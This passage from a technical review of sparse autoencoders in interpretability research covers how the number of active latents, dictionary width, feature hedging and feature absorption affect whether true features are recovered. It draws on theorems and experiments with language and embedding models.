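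*SynthSAEBench* (2026) also found, on larger synthetic data sets, that the autoencoders that reconstruct best can differ from those that best recover the true features. Autoencoders that choose their latents by matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, but Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had the latents that best matched the true features. The same pattern appeared when all features were rarer and k was proportionally lower.

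### When k is too large

With k = 18 in the model with 11 active features, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. With k = 5, every latent was affected. The two errors differ because the true dictionary can still reconstruct the data perfectly when k is too large. It still minimizes the loss, but other dictionaries do too, as in the square with k = 2. If k is too small, the true dictionary has a higher loss than other dictionaries that compete with it.

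A theorem by Peng and colleagues has a similar limit. It assumes that K features are active per input, that all combinations of K features occur with sufficiently varied values, and that the dictionaries satisfy a form of restricted isometry. Under these conditions, no dictionary of any width can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K active atoms, and a dictionary narrower than the true one needs at least 2K. The theorem does not exclude other dictionaries of the same width that use more than K atoms. For example, if every activation is a positive multiple of e1 or e2, the atoms e1 and e2 − e1 also fit the data when two atoms can be active instead of one, because e2 is the sum of those two atoms.

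The result also depends on how k changes during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with k = 20, lowered it to the correct 11 over 25,000 steps and trained for another 5,000, and the autoencoder found the true features. When they started with k = 2 and raised it to 11 on the same schedule, many latents remained wrong. Someone unsure of k would therefore do better to start too high and lower it.

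JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, were less sensitive to the setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them with a method from Anthropic that replaces the L1 penalty with λ Σ tanh(4z_j), for atoms of length one. The tanh function flattens so quickly that at a latent value of 1, its slope is about 0.5% of the slope of an L1 penalty with the same λ. Strong latents therefore hardly shrink, and the penalty on them is roughly proportional to their number. The average number of active latents stayed near the correct value of 11 over a wide range of λ.

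### Searching for k in language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing k for real activations from the decoder alone, using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of atoms. If true features are perpendicular but each atom also contains a share γ_i of some common feature, atoms i and j have a cosine of γ_i γ_j instead of zero. Mixing should therefore raise the average, and the best k should give the lowest average. In the toy model with 50 features, the minimum was at the correct k of 11. It stayed roughly there when the features were put in 40 dimensions, which forced them to overlap.

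They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, varying k. As an independent check, they ran more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a classifier can predict a property of a text from only a few latents. For Llama, the average cosine had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a long range of k but rose sharply when k was low. In both models, the sharp rise began just below a k of about 200, where probing also worked best. For layer 12 of Gemma, they estimated the right k to be 200 to 250, yet most of the publicly available autoencoders they surveyed had fewer than 100 active latents per input.

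This is good evidence that many autoencoders use too small a k, but weaker evidence for any exact value. The measure assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. If related features in a language model point in similar directions, the dictionary with the lowest average cosine may not be the true one. The measure also can't detect the two false solutions at the start of this section, because reversing or rotating a whole dictionary leaves every absolute cosine unchanged. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values of k, alongside other tests such as probing.

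Those other tests can be unreliable too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite, partly by rerunning them on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. Two metrics failed several checks, and the rest were noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than expected. A small peak in a benchmark score is therefore a weak reason to prefer one k over another.

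A single k may also not suit all latents. At k = 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, most projections of the activations onto the atoms were closer to zero than at k = 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group of large projections appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this k was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which could explain why it kept its probing performance at high k better than BatchTopK.

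Peng and colleagues support the main argument with autoencoders trained on text embeddings. In narrower dictionaries, a latent for words beginning with "a" split into latents for more specific prefixes. The splitting disappeared when they raised k, the number of active latents, to the value they used for the widest dictionaries, which suggests that k had been too small. They also found that latents for related prefixes had a median cosine of 0.144 at width 32,768 but only 0.008 at width 131,072. The wider autoencoder also had twice the k, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of k from that of width. In their simulations, recovery tolerated some error in k, so k may not need to be exactly right, as it does in the toy models of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

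The best k also depends on the autoencoder's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an autoencoder with only 25 latents on the toy model with 50 features, the average cosine was lowest at a k of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features that were active at once. Even at that k, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

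## How many latents are enough

An autoencoder needs at least one latent per true feature to recover them all, and nobody knows how many features a language model has. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that even very wide autoencoders appear to miss some. Most autoencoders are therefore probably too narrow to recover every feature, so it is important to know what a narrow one can still recover.

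Cui and colleagues claimed in 2025 that it cannot recover even some of the features, although their example showed only that its reconstruction fails. A smaller example contradicts the claim. Take two perpendicular features that never occur together and always have the value 1. Feature one is active in 3% of inputs and feature two in 1%. The autoencoder has a single latent, tied weights and no offsets. If its atom has length one and lies at an angle θ between the two features, the squared error is sin²θ when feature one is active and cos²θ when feature two is. The expected loss is

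0.03 sin²θ + 0.01 cos²θ = 0.01 + 0.02 sin²θ,

which is lowest at θ = 0. The best latent points exactly along feature one and ignores feature two. If both features were equally common, as Cui and colleagues' data model assumes, every angle between them would give the same loss, but a small L1 penalty would favor one feature or the other over a mixture. A narrow autoencoder can thus recover some features, and which ones depends on how common they are.

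### The price of a smaller dictionary

Peng and colleagues turned this idea into a general theory in 2026. They define a dictionary as m atoms of length one, together with a rule that gives every input a nonnegative code with at most k active atoms. The atoms must satisfy the lower bound of restricted isometry, ‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries, where B is the matrix of atoms and γ > 0 is fixed. The rule can be an exhaustive search, so the theory does not cover the limits of a one-step encoder. The true features also form such a dictionary, with M atoms and at most K active for any input.

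Their Theorem 1 shows that a rival dictionary with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K of them on some input to reproduce every activation exactly. The theorem assumes that feature values vary enough that, for every set of K features, no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all of that set's codes.

Suppose K = 1 and the true dictionary has the atoms e1, e2 and (e1 + e2)/√2. A rival dictionary without the third atom still reconstructs every input exactly, but it needs two active atoms instead of one for inputs that contain the third feature. This shows that a rival can reconstruct every input with a maximum of exactly 2K active atoms.

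The proof starts with a set of K true features. The rival represents each of their joint activations with one of its finitely many supports. Because the values are so varied, the span of a single rival support must contain all K true atoms. Every true atom is therefore a combination of a few rival atoms, called its ingredients. Any group of up to 2K true atoms is linearly independent, so it has at least as many ingredients as members. Any group of up to K true atoms lies in the span of one rival support, so it has at most k ingredients in total.

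If k is below 2K, larger groups must also have at least as many ingredients as members. If some group had too few, we could take the smallest such group. Peng and colleagues connect its members into a tree, where each link stands for a different ingredient shared by the two members it joins. The group has more than 2K members, so the tree contains a smaller tree with exactly 2K links. We can color the members of this smaller tree black and white so that linked members have different colors. One color has at most K members, yet every link touches one of them, so together these members have at least 2K ingredients, which is more than k. This is a contradiction, so no such group exists. Hall's marriage theorem then lets us assign each true atom its own ingredient, so the rival has at least M atoms.

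For randomly chosen true directions, a further theorem in the same paper gives a steeper price. With probability 1, an exact rival with m atoms, where m is larger than the number of dimensions n_p, needs

k ≥ 1 + (n_p − 1)(M − m)/M.

Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 100,000 features, 50 of them active at a time. Removing a single atom raises the required k from 50 to at least 100, by Theorem 1. Removing 10,000 raises it to at least 411. Removing half is impossible because the required k would be too large for the isometry condition.

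### Which features a narrow dictionary keeps

With a realistic k, a narrow autoencoder can therefore only approximate the activations. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let p_i be the share of inputs in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. The theorem says that a dictionary of size m recovers every feature with

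p_i ≥ C · T(m).

A feature is recovered if a learned atom has a cosine above η with the true atom and that learned atom's latent, with a suitable threshold, detects the feature with an F1 score above η. We can choose any η below 1. The constant C depends on η, K and the data's regularity, but not on m or M.

The theorem assumes that every input has exactly K active features with well-spread values, and that for any two features, each regularly occurs without the other. The dictionary must use k = K, and its loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible loss for its size. This last requirement becomes very strict as m approaches M, because the best possible loss approaches zero while the errors of a one-step encoder do not.

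For example, suppose that p_i is proportional to 1/i², apart from some flattening among the most common features. T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so the condition becomes i ≤ √(m/C). If C were 4, the theorem would guarantee the 32 most common features at width 4,096 and the 181 most common at width 131,072. The number of guaranteed features grows with width, but as a share of the latents it falls from 0.8% to 0.14%. More generally, if p_i is proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, the number grows like m^(1−1/α). With α = 1.2, making the autoencoder 32 times wider would multiply the number by only about 1.8.

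The proof first considers a dictionary that keeps the m most common true atoms and their correct codes. Its expected squared error is at most K · T(m), and the learned dictionary's error is at most a constant factor larger. So if feature i's frequency is much larger than T(m), most inputs that contain the feature must have small errors.

The hard step is to show that when a dictionary accurately reconstructs the activations of one true support, a single learned support spans almost the same space. Different activations could in principle use different learned supports. But the isometry condition forces similar activations to have similar codes, so a latent that is clearly active at one point stays active nearby. The proof finds one such latent, then a smaller neighborhood where a second is also active throughout, and continues until it has found all K. Feature i is the only feature shared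 by all the accurately reconstructed supports that contain it, so their true spaces intersect only along atom i, and the learned spaces intersect along a single learned atom close to it.

The constant C is too large for the guarantee to be useful as a numerical prediction. With the choices made in the proof, C is larger than 4(8K)^K, which is about 10^15 for K = 8. If feature frequencies fall as 1/i², an autoencoder would then need more than 10^15 latents before the theorem guaranteed recovery of even the most common feature. Peng and colleagues say their bound is probably not tight. In simulations with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions and 8 features active at a time, trained autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

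### Tests across widths and training data

If the recovery principle describes real autoencoders, many directions in a small one should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). They computed about 90 million embeddings with each model and trained TopK autoencoders on them, with widths from 512 to 131,072 and k rising from 32 to 128 as the width increased.

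They paired the atoms of each autoencoder with those of every larger one, allowing each atom one partner and requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. An atom counted as persistent if it had a partner in every larger autoencoder. At width 4,096, 72.6% of atoms were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. When they compared the latents' activations instead, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

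Since the theorem assumes one fixed k, they also replaced some of the smaller autoencoders with versions trained at k = 128. In most cases, fewer of their atoms persisted:

| Width | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

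The theory also predicts that autoencoders trained on different texts share the features that are common in both sets. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of data. Between 26% and 59% of atoms had a match in an autoencoder trained on another mixture. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. The data sets were therefore probably not so similar that any method would have found the same directions. But one of the five mixtures contained all the others, so the higher figures may partly reflect shared training data.

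A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But it still allows an angle of about 46 degrees, wide enough to match atoms that mix features. An atom that merges two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for an atom that represents only one of them. And if an atom matches one at width 8,192 and another at width 16,384, those two can be perpendicular to each other. Persistence at this threshold therefore shows that related directions recur, but not that any of them is a true feature.

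More common latents were also more likely to persist. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of comparisons. The recovery principle predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that training has more examples of common directions to learn from. The results support the general picture of a growing core of common features, but they can't be used to test the theorem's numerical bound, which is so low that hardly any result could violate it. They also come from text embeddings, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal layers of language models next.

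### What happens to the missing features

A feature without its own latent can still distort other latents. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. When two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent can reduce the reconstruction error by including part of the other feature.

They demonstrated this with an autoencoder that had a single latent, offsets and an L1 penalty. The data had two perpendicular features, f1 and f2, in 50 dimensions. Active features always had the value 1, and f1 was active in a quarter of inputs.

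A short calculation predicts the result if we ignore the penalty and assume that the latent is active exactly when f1 is. When the latent is off, the best reconstruction is the average of what remains, which is P(f2 | not f1) times f2. The decoder's offset can supply this. When the latent is on, the best reconstruction is f1 plus P(f2 | f1) times f2. The atom has to supply the difference:

f1 + [P(f2 | f1) − P(f2 | not f1)] f2.

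| Relation | P(f2 given f1) | P(f2 without f1) | Predicted part of f2 | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | f1 only |
| f2 occurs only with f1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | f1 plus about a quarter of f2 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Some f2, unless the penalty is strong |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | f1 minus some f2 |

In the independent case, the offset included 0.2 of f2, as the calculation predicts. A strong L1 penalty removed the mixing only for the positive correlation, because there a latent that contains some f2 also responds when f2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. When f2 never occurs alone, or when the latent contains a negative amount of it, mixing causes no extra activity, so the penalty doesn't prevent it.

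With two latents instead of one, the autoencoder recovered both features perfectly in the two correlated cases, even with a weak penalty. The correlation was therefore harmful only because the autoencoder had one latent too few.

Chanin and colleagues also computed the loss of a tied autoencoder without training it. In one case, f1 occurred alone in 30% of inputs and together with f2 in another 10%. With an atom at an angle θ from f1 towards f2, and no penalty, the expected loss is

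0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

The minimum is 0.070, at about 17 degrees, compared with 0.1 for the pure atom f1. Swapping the two frequencies moves the best angle to about 40 degrees. These two mixed atoms have cosines of 0.96 and 0.76 with f1, so both would pass a matching test with a threshold of 0.7.

Hedging also helps explain the condition in Theorem 2. Suppose the features are perpendicular, active features have the value 1, and there is no offset. Then a latent that is active exactly when feature i is active mixes in each missing feature j with weight P(j | i). This weight is at most p_j/p_i, so the weights of all the missing features sum to at most T(m)/p_i. The latent therefore stays nearly pure if its own feature is much more common than all the missing ones combined, which is the theorem's condition without its enormous constant.

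To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b, then added 64 latents to each and continued training. They also trained a copy without the added latents on the same tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, adding the new latent should have removed that part. Hedging degree is how far the old atoms moved within the span of the 64 new atoms, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions.

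Hedging degree was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but stayed above zero even at 65,536. A separate case study added one latent to an autoencoder that already had 8,192 latents. The new latent came to respond to links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links.

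The case study fits the theory well, but the comparison across widths is harder to interpret because adding 64 latents enlarges an autoencoder of width 128 by 50% and one of width 65,536 by only 0.1%. The random directions are also a weak control. Training moves atoms mainly along directions in which the activations vary, and the new atoms lie along such directions, while random ones mostly don't. Some movement towards or away from the new atoms would therefore be likely even without hedging.

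### When there are too many latents

If missing latents cause hedging, the obvious remedy is to add more. Under an L1 penalty, however, an autoencoder can also have too many, as Dorrell shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026). The loss there is

‖x_p − b − D z‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁,

with nonnegative codes, atoms of length one and an offset b. There is no encoder, so each activation gets its best possible code.

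Suppose an activation uses two different atoms, d1 and d2, with values z1 and z2. A single new atom in the direction of z1 d1 + z2 d2 could produce the same reconstruction. Its value would be the length of this sum, which is less than z1 + z2 by the triangle inequality, so the penalty would fall. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary therefore uses at most one atom per activation.

Activations can share an atom only if they lie on the same ray, meaning a half-line that starts at b. Activations within a distance λ of b need no atom, because the penalty would outweigh the better reconstruction. Extra latents therefore stop helping once there is one for each ray that contains an activation farther than λ from b. As λ approaches zero, the best b becomes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on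 two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm.

When several superposed features with varying values are active at once, almost every activation lies on its own ray, and hardly any ray points along a true atom. The widest dictionary then consists of the observed combinations instead of the features.

A single spare latent is enough for the loss to favour combinations of features. Suppose the features are perpendicular, the dictionary is the true one, and b = 0. The penalty reduces every active latent by λ, so an input with K active features has a reconstruction error of length λ√K. A new latent along this error, with a small value z, reduces the squared error by about 2zλ√K and adds 2zλ to the penalty. This lowers the loss whenever K is at least 2. Dorrell shows that, in general, a small new latent can lower the loss exactly when some activation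 has a reconstruction error longer than λ.

For example, let two perpendicular features both have the value 1, with λ = 0.1. The true atoms give a loss of 0.38 on this input, while a single atom along their sum gives 0.27. Rare combinations reduce the average loss less than common ones, so a limited number of spare latents will tend to go to common combinations. Reaching the limit of one atom per ray would take far more latents than researchers use, since they train autoencoders on millions or billions of activations.

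This result is compatible with the recovery principle because the two theories use different losses and constraints. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active atoms to K but don't penalize their values, so replacing two atoms with one brings no benefit when both fit within the limit. Their isometry condition also excludes a dictionary with an atom for every ray, because it keeps the cosine between any two atoms at or below 1 − γ². When K is at least 2, it also rules out an atom that is the sum of two others.

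Under these constraints, extra width would be harmless. The span-intersection argument also works for an exact dictionary with more than M atoms and the correct k. Such a dictionary must contain every true atom, and its codes must assign zero to every other atom.

A real TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but its training doesn't enforce the isometry condition either. If k is too small, combination atoms become useful again, as in the earlier example with one latent for "feature one alone" and another for "both". In the embedding experiments, Peng and colleagues found that wider autoencoders kept about as many common latents as narrower ones and added many rare ones. By contrast, with k-means clustering, which assigns each input to a single center, all the groups became smaller as their number grew. This suggests that at widths up to 131,072, these autoencoders did not simply divide the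 data into ever finer groups, but it is only weak evidence about autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty.

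## Features that occur together or form hierarchies

An autoencoder can meet all three conditions and still learn a wrong dictionary, because the data may not contain the features in enough different combinations. The classical proofs identify an atom by intersecting the subspaces of the supports that contain it, so for any two features they require inputs that contain each one without the other. The data model of Cui and colleagues provides such inputs because each feature is active independently of the rest. In real text, however, some features occur only with others. For example, every sentence about labradors is also about dogs.

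### Features that always occur together

Suppose features 1 and 2 are active on exactly the same inputs, with values x₁ and x₂. For any t ≥ 0,

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = (x₁ + t x₂)w₁ + x₂(w₂ − t w₁).

Both sides of this equation give the same activation from two nonnegative values, so replacing w₂ with w₂ − t w₁ in the dictionary gives an equally good fit for every t. The pair therefore cannot be identified from fit and sparsity.

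If the two values also keep a fixed ratio, x₂ = c x₁, the activations contain the features only as x₁(w₁ + c w₂), and no method can split that single direction into the original two. If the ratio varies, the distribution of the values contains further information. For example, when the ratio takes every positive value, w₁ and w₂ are the edges of the wedge that the activations fill. But reconstruction error and a limit on k don't use this information.

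### A parent and its child

Features that always occur together are an extreme case. Hierarchies are more common. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines a hierarchy as a pair of features in which the child is active only when the parent is. For example, "dog" can occur without "labrador", but not the reverse.

Some supports that contain "dog" contain "poodle" rather than "labrador", so "dog" is the only feature that all of them share. Every support that contains "labrador" also contains "dog". Intersecting the subspaces therefore identifies the direction of the parent, "dog", but for the child, "labrador", it identifies only the plane spanned by the two directions.

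The identity above describes the remaining freedom, with "dog" as feature 1 and "labrador" as feature 2. If their directions are e1 and e2, an input with feature values 3 and 2 has the activation (3, 2). With t = 0.5, the labrador atom becomes (−0.5, 1) and the dog latent rises to 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The reconstruction, 4·(1, 0) + 2·(−0.5, 1), is still (3, 2). A poodle with the activation (3, 0) still gets the code (3, 0).

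Peng and colleagues point out that both latents stay active on the same inputs for every t ≥ 0. A researcher who labels latents by the texts that activate them would see no difference between the two dictionaries. Steering would reveal a difference, because adding the atom (−0.5, 1) makes the activation more like "labrador" and less like "dog".

A negative t is also possible, as long as the dog latent stays at or above zero. With t = −1, the labrador atom is (1, 1) and the dog latent for the activation (3, 2) is 3 − 2 = 1. If the activation is (2, 2), the dog latent is 0 even though the input contains the parent feature, dog.

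### Splitting and absorption

Researchers had noticed such gaps in trained autoencoders. In feature splitting, one latent in a small autoencoder corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues coined the term "feature absorption" for a less visible problem, in which a latent seems to represent a general feature but does not activate on some inputs that have it. On those inputs, a more specific latent supplies the general feature's direction instead.

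A toy experiment produced absorption using four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an L1 autoencoder with four latents. Active features had the value 1. Feature zero was active in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When all four features were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When feature one could occur only with feature zero, the latent for feature zero was active only when feature zero occurred without feature one, and the atom for feature one pointed along the sum of both features. The latents for the other two features remained correct.

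The L1 penalty explains the change because it is lower for a single atom along the sum of two features than for a separate latent for each. The encoder can compute this easily by subtracting feature one from feature zero, which gives 1 when feature zero is alone and 0 when both are present. Hedging disappeared once the autoencoder had a latent for each feature, but absorption occurs even when no latent is missing.

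In their main experiment, Chanin and colleagues asked the language model Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word, a spelling task where the correct labels are known. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict that letter from the model's activations, and compared it with the most similar latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders. No autoencoder matched the probe's accuracy.

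In one autoencoder for layer 3, a latent for "starts with S" reached an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on the word "short". A latent that responded to variants of "short" activated instead. Its atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction, about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the first latent typically did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe direction.

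Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe direction from that latent's atom. This is strong evidence that the model was using the absorbed component, and that the missing activation was more than a labelling error.

To measure how common absorption is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its atom pointed slightly towards the probe direction. They found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser autoencoders. The measure probably underestimates absorption,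 because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakly active. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma, because in later layers the information has moved to another position in the text.

Splitting can be harmless compared with absorption. One autoencoder had separate latents for words beginning with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", and someone looking for "starts with L" could combine the two. Absorption, however, leaves exceptions that are hard to predict from a latent's usual behaviour.

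### Why an L1 penalty makes hierarchies unstable

Dorrell showed in 2026 that absorption and splitting follow from the L1 loss itself. The analysis uses the same loss as the earlier result on excess width and gives a condition that every local minimum must satisfy.

With two latents, the condition follows from a small change to the code. Let θ be the angle between their atoms. Lower latent 1 by ε times the value of latent 2, and add ε times atom 1 to atom 2, so that the reconstruction stays the same. Atom 2 now has a length of about 1 + ε cos θ. Restoring it to length one makes latent 2 larger by the same factor. The average total activation therefore falls by

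ε(1 − cos θ) · mean(z₂).

The catch is that latent 1 may become negative on inputs where it was zero. If M is the largest value of latent 2 on those inputs, raising latent 1 by εM everywhere repairs this, and the offset b can cancel the effect on the reconstruction. The repair adds εM to the penalised total. The change lowers the loss unless

M ≥ (1 − cos θ) · mean(z₂).

The same must hold with the two latents exchanged. Raising latent 1 instead of lowering it gives another condition, which holds whenever the two latents are sometimes off together and M meets this bound.

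In a hierarchy where latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador", "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so M is zero. The inequality then holds only if cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical, so the true pair is never a local minimum, whatever its directions.

The requirement is easy to meet without a strict hierarchy. Suppose "labrador" is active in 5% of inputs with the value 1, so its mean is 0.05, and its atom is perpendicular to that of "dog". Then the requirement is met if "dog" is off and the labrador latent is at least 0.05 on one input.

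With more latents, the condition applies to all the cosines of one atom together. For each input where latent d is off, Dorrell plots a point whose coordinates are each latent's deviation from its mean, divided by that mean. The cosines between atom d and all the atoms, with their signs reversed, give the coordinates of another point. This point must lie inside the convex hull of the plotted points, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them.

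Features can satisfy this condition without being independent. They satisfy it if, among the inputs where any given latent is off, the others still reach the extremes of their ranges in all combinations. Mutually exclusive categories with perpendicular atoms also satisfy it, as long as some inputs contain none of them. Splitting turns a hierarchy into such categories by giving each kind of dog its own latent. Absorption does the same, but groups all dogs without a latent of their own into one category.

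In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the absorbed pair meets this condition by a wide margin. Its atoms have a cosine of 0.71, so each latent must reach at least 0.29 times its mean while the other is off. The latent for both features reaches 20 times its mean, and the latent for feature zero alone reaches 5 times its mean. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets it may still not be a minimum.

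### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the condition on a public L1 autoencoder with 24,576 latents. It was trained on layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small, with text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of 65,024 sampled tokens, which gave 14 million ordered pairs. None violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and again none violated it. A partial search through sets of up to 100 latents also found no violations.

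Dorrell then applied the same autoencoder to other layers while the model read the same text:

| Layer | Violating pairs |
|---|---|
| 4 | 146 |
| 6 | 22 |
| 7 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0 |
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 |

Every violation was a strict hierarchy. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 pairs had the same parent, a latent that was active on every token near the start of a text, so other latents that responded only near the start became its children. At layer 8, that latent was active on between 6% and 38% of those tokens. The count for layer 10 means little because the autoencoder's reconstruction there was worse than predicting the average activation.

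Changing the data had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent that responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", was active on so much foreign text that ordinary grammar latents were active only where it was. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of a latent that responds to islands and beaches in English.

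These results fit the theory, but finding no violations among 14 million pairs is weaker evidence than it seems, because a pair passes if the child is active just once, strongly enough, without the parent. This can happen within 65,024 tokens even when the hierarchy is nearly perfect, particularly with an imperfect encoder. The violations found elsewhere show that pairs can fail the test, but not whether GPT-2's own features form hierarchies that the autoencoder has reorganised.

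### When parent and child can both return

Peng and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in their Theorem 3, which extends the recovery principle to families of one parent and two children. Each input activates a fixed number of families, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child. Both children must occur regularly, whichever other families are active. For any two families, each must also occur regularly without the other. Finally, the values of the active features must cover all combinations between 0 and 1.

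Under these assumptions, a dictionary with the correct k and a nearly optimal loss has separate latents for the parent and both children of every sufficiently common family. With suitable thresholds, these latents are active on almost exactly the inputs that contain their features. A family is sufficiently common if it meets the frequency condition from the recovery principle, with families in place of features and m/3 in place of the width m.

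The proof matches each true support to a learned one, then intersects the learned supports for each feature. The learned supports for "dog" have one latent in common, which must be the dog latent. The learned supports for "labrador" have two, the dog latent and one other, which must be the labrador latent. This determines when each latent is active but not the value of t, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the child's direction.

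Peng and colleagues use three perpendicular features, "pet", "cat" and "dog", to illustrate what happens at smaller widths. Each input contains "pet" and either "cat" or "dog", both with the value 1.

| Latents for the family | Best atoms | Squared error | One latent active for every pet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 | 0 | No |
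| 3 | pet, cat and dog | 0 | Yes |

They predict that a parent latent can vanish at medium width and return at large width. In this example, however, the values are fixed, and two latents already give zero error with only one active per input, so a third has no advantage. A separate parent latent becomes useful only when the values vary. If an input has "pet" at 1 and "cat" at 0.5, the best combination of the two mixed atoms leaves a squared error of 0.083, while the three separate atoms leave no error.

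Their experiments on text embeddings included a hierarchy of word prefixes, in which the parent "a" has children such as "ab" and "ap". For the Gemini embedding model, they chose the latent with the highest F1 score for the category "a" at each width and measured its recall, meaning the share of words on which it was active:

| Width | k | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
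| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained a sizeable part of the "a" direction, as expected under absorption. At width 131,072, the general latent reappeared alongside separate latents for the specific prefixes. The F1 score for "a" therefore fell and then rose as width increased.

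The dip disappeared with a larger k, so the example is better evidence about k than about width. A small k may also help explain why Chanin and colleagues saw more absorption in sparser autoencoders, though they studied a language model's internal layers rather than text embeddings.

Peng and colleagues also tested hierarchies of places and of organisms. In all three domains and at every level, the average F1 score for the best single latent was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. Parent and child scores could in principle both improve without one autoencoder recovering both features in a pair, so they also counted the pairs that a single autoencoder recovered with two distinct latents. That count generally rose with width.

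The widest Gemini autoencoder had 114,762 parent-child pairs among its latents, such as "music" and "jazz". This doesn't contradict Dorrell's finding of no strict hierarchies, because the criterion for a pair required the parent to be active in at least about 70% of the child's occurrences, not all of them. Such a pair can easily pass the convex-hull test.

Peng and colleagues found more direct evidence of the difference between activity and direction in simulated hierarchies. At width 128, only 61.5% of atoms had a match in every larger autoencoder, but over 90% of latents did when compared by activity. At width 2,048, 91.8% of atoms had a match. The freedom in t could explain part of the gap at width 128, although a narrow autoencoder also mixes features for other reasons.

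### Which assumptions separate the two results

Dorrell's result rules out a strict hierarchy of latents, while Theorem 3 guarantees a close approximation to one. Both results can be true because they use different losses.

Suppose an input contains "dog" at 0.4 and "labrador" at 0.8, along perpendicular directions. The true code has a total activation of 1.2. Setting t = −0.25 moves a little of "dog" into the labrador atom. After rescaling that atom to length one, the code is about (0.2, 0.82), a total of 1.02, so its L1 penalty is lower. With a limit of k = 2 instead, the two codes score equally, because both have two active latents and reconstruct the input exactly.

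If "dog" is 0.1 and "labrador" is 0.8, an exact reconstruction with the altered atom would need a dog latent of −0.1. Because the code must be nonnegative, it leaves a squared error of about 0.009. Under the hard limit on k, inputs like this one increase the loss for every negative t, and nothing offsets the increase. Under an L1 penalty, the lower penalty on other inputs outweighs these errors when the change is small enough.

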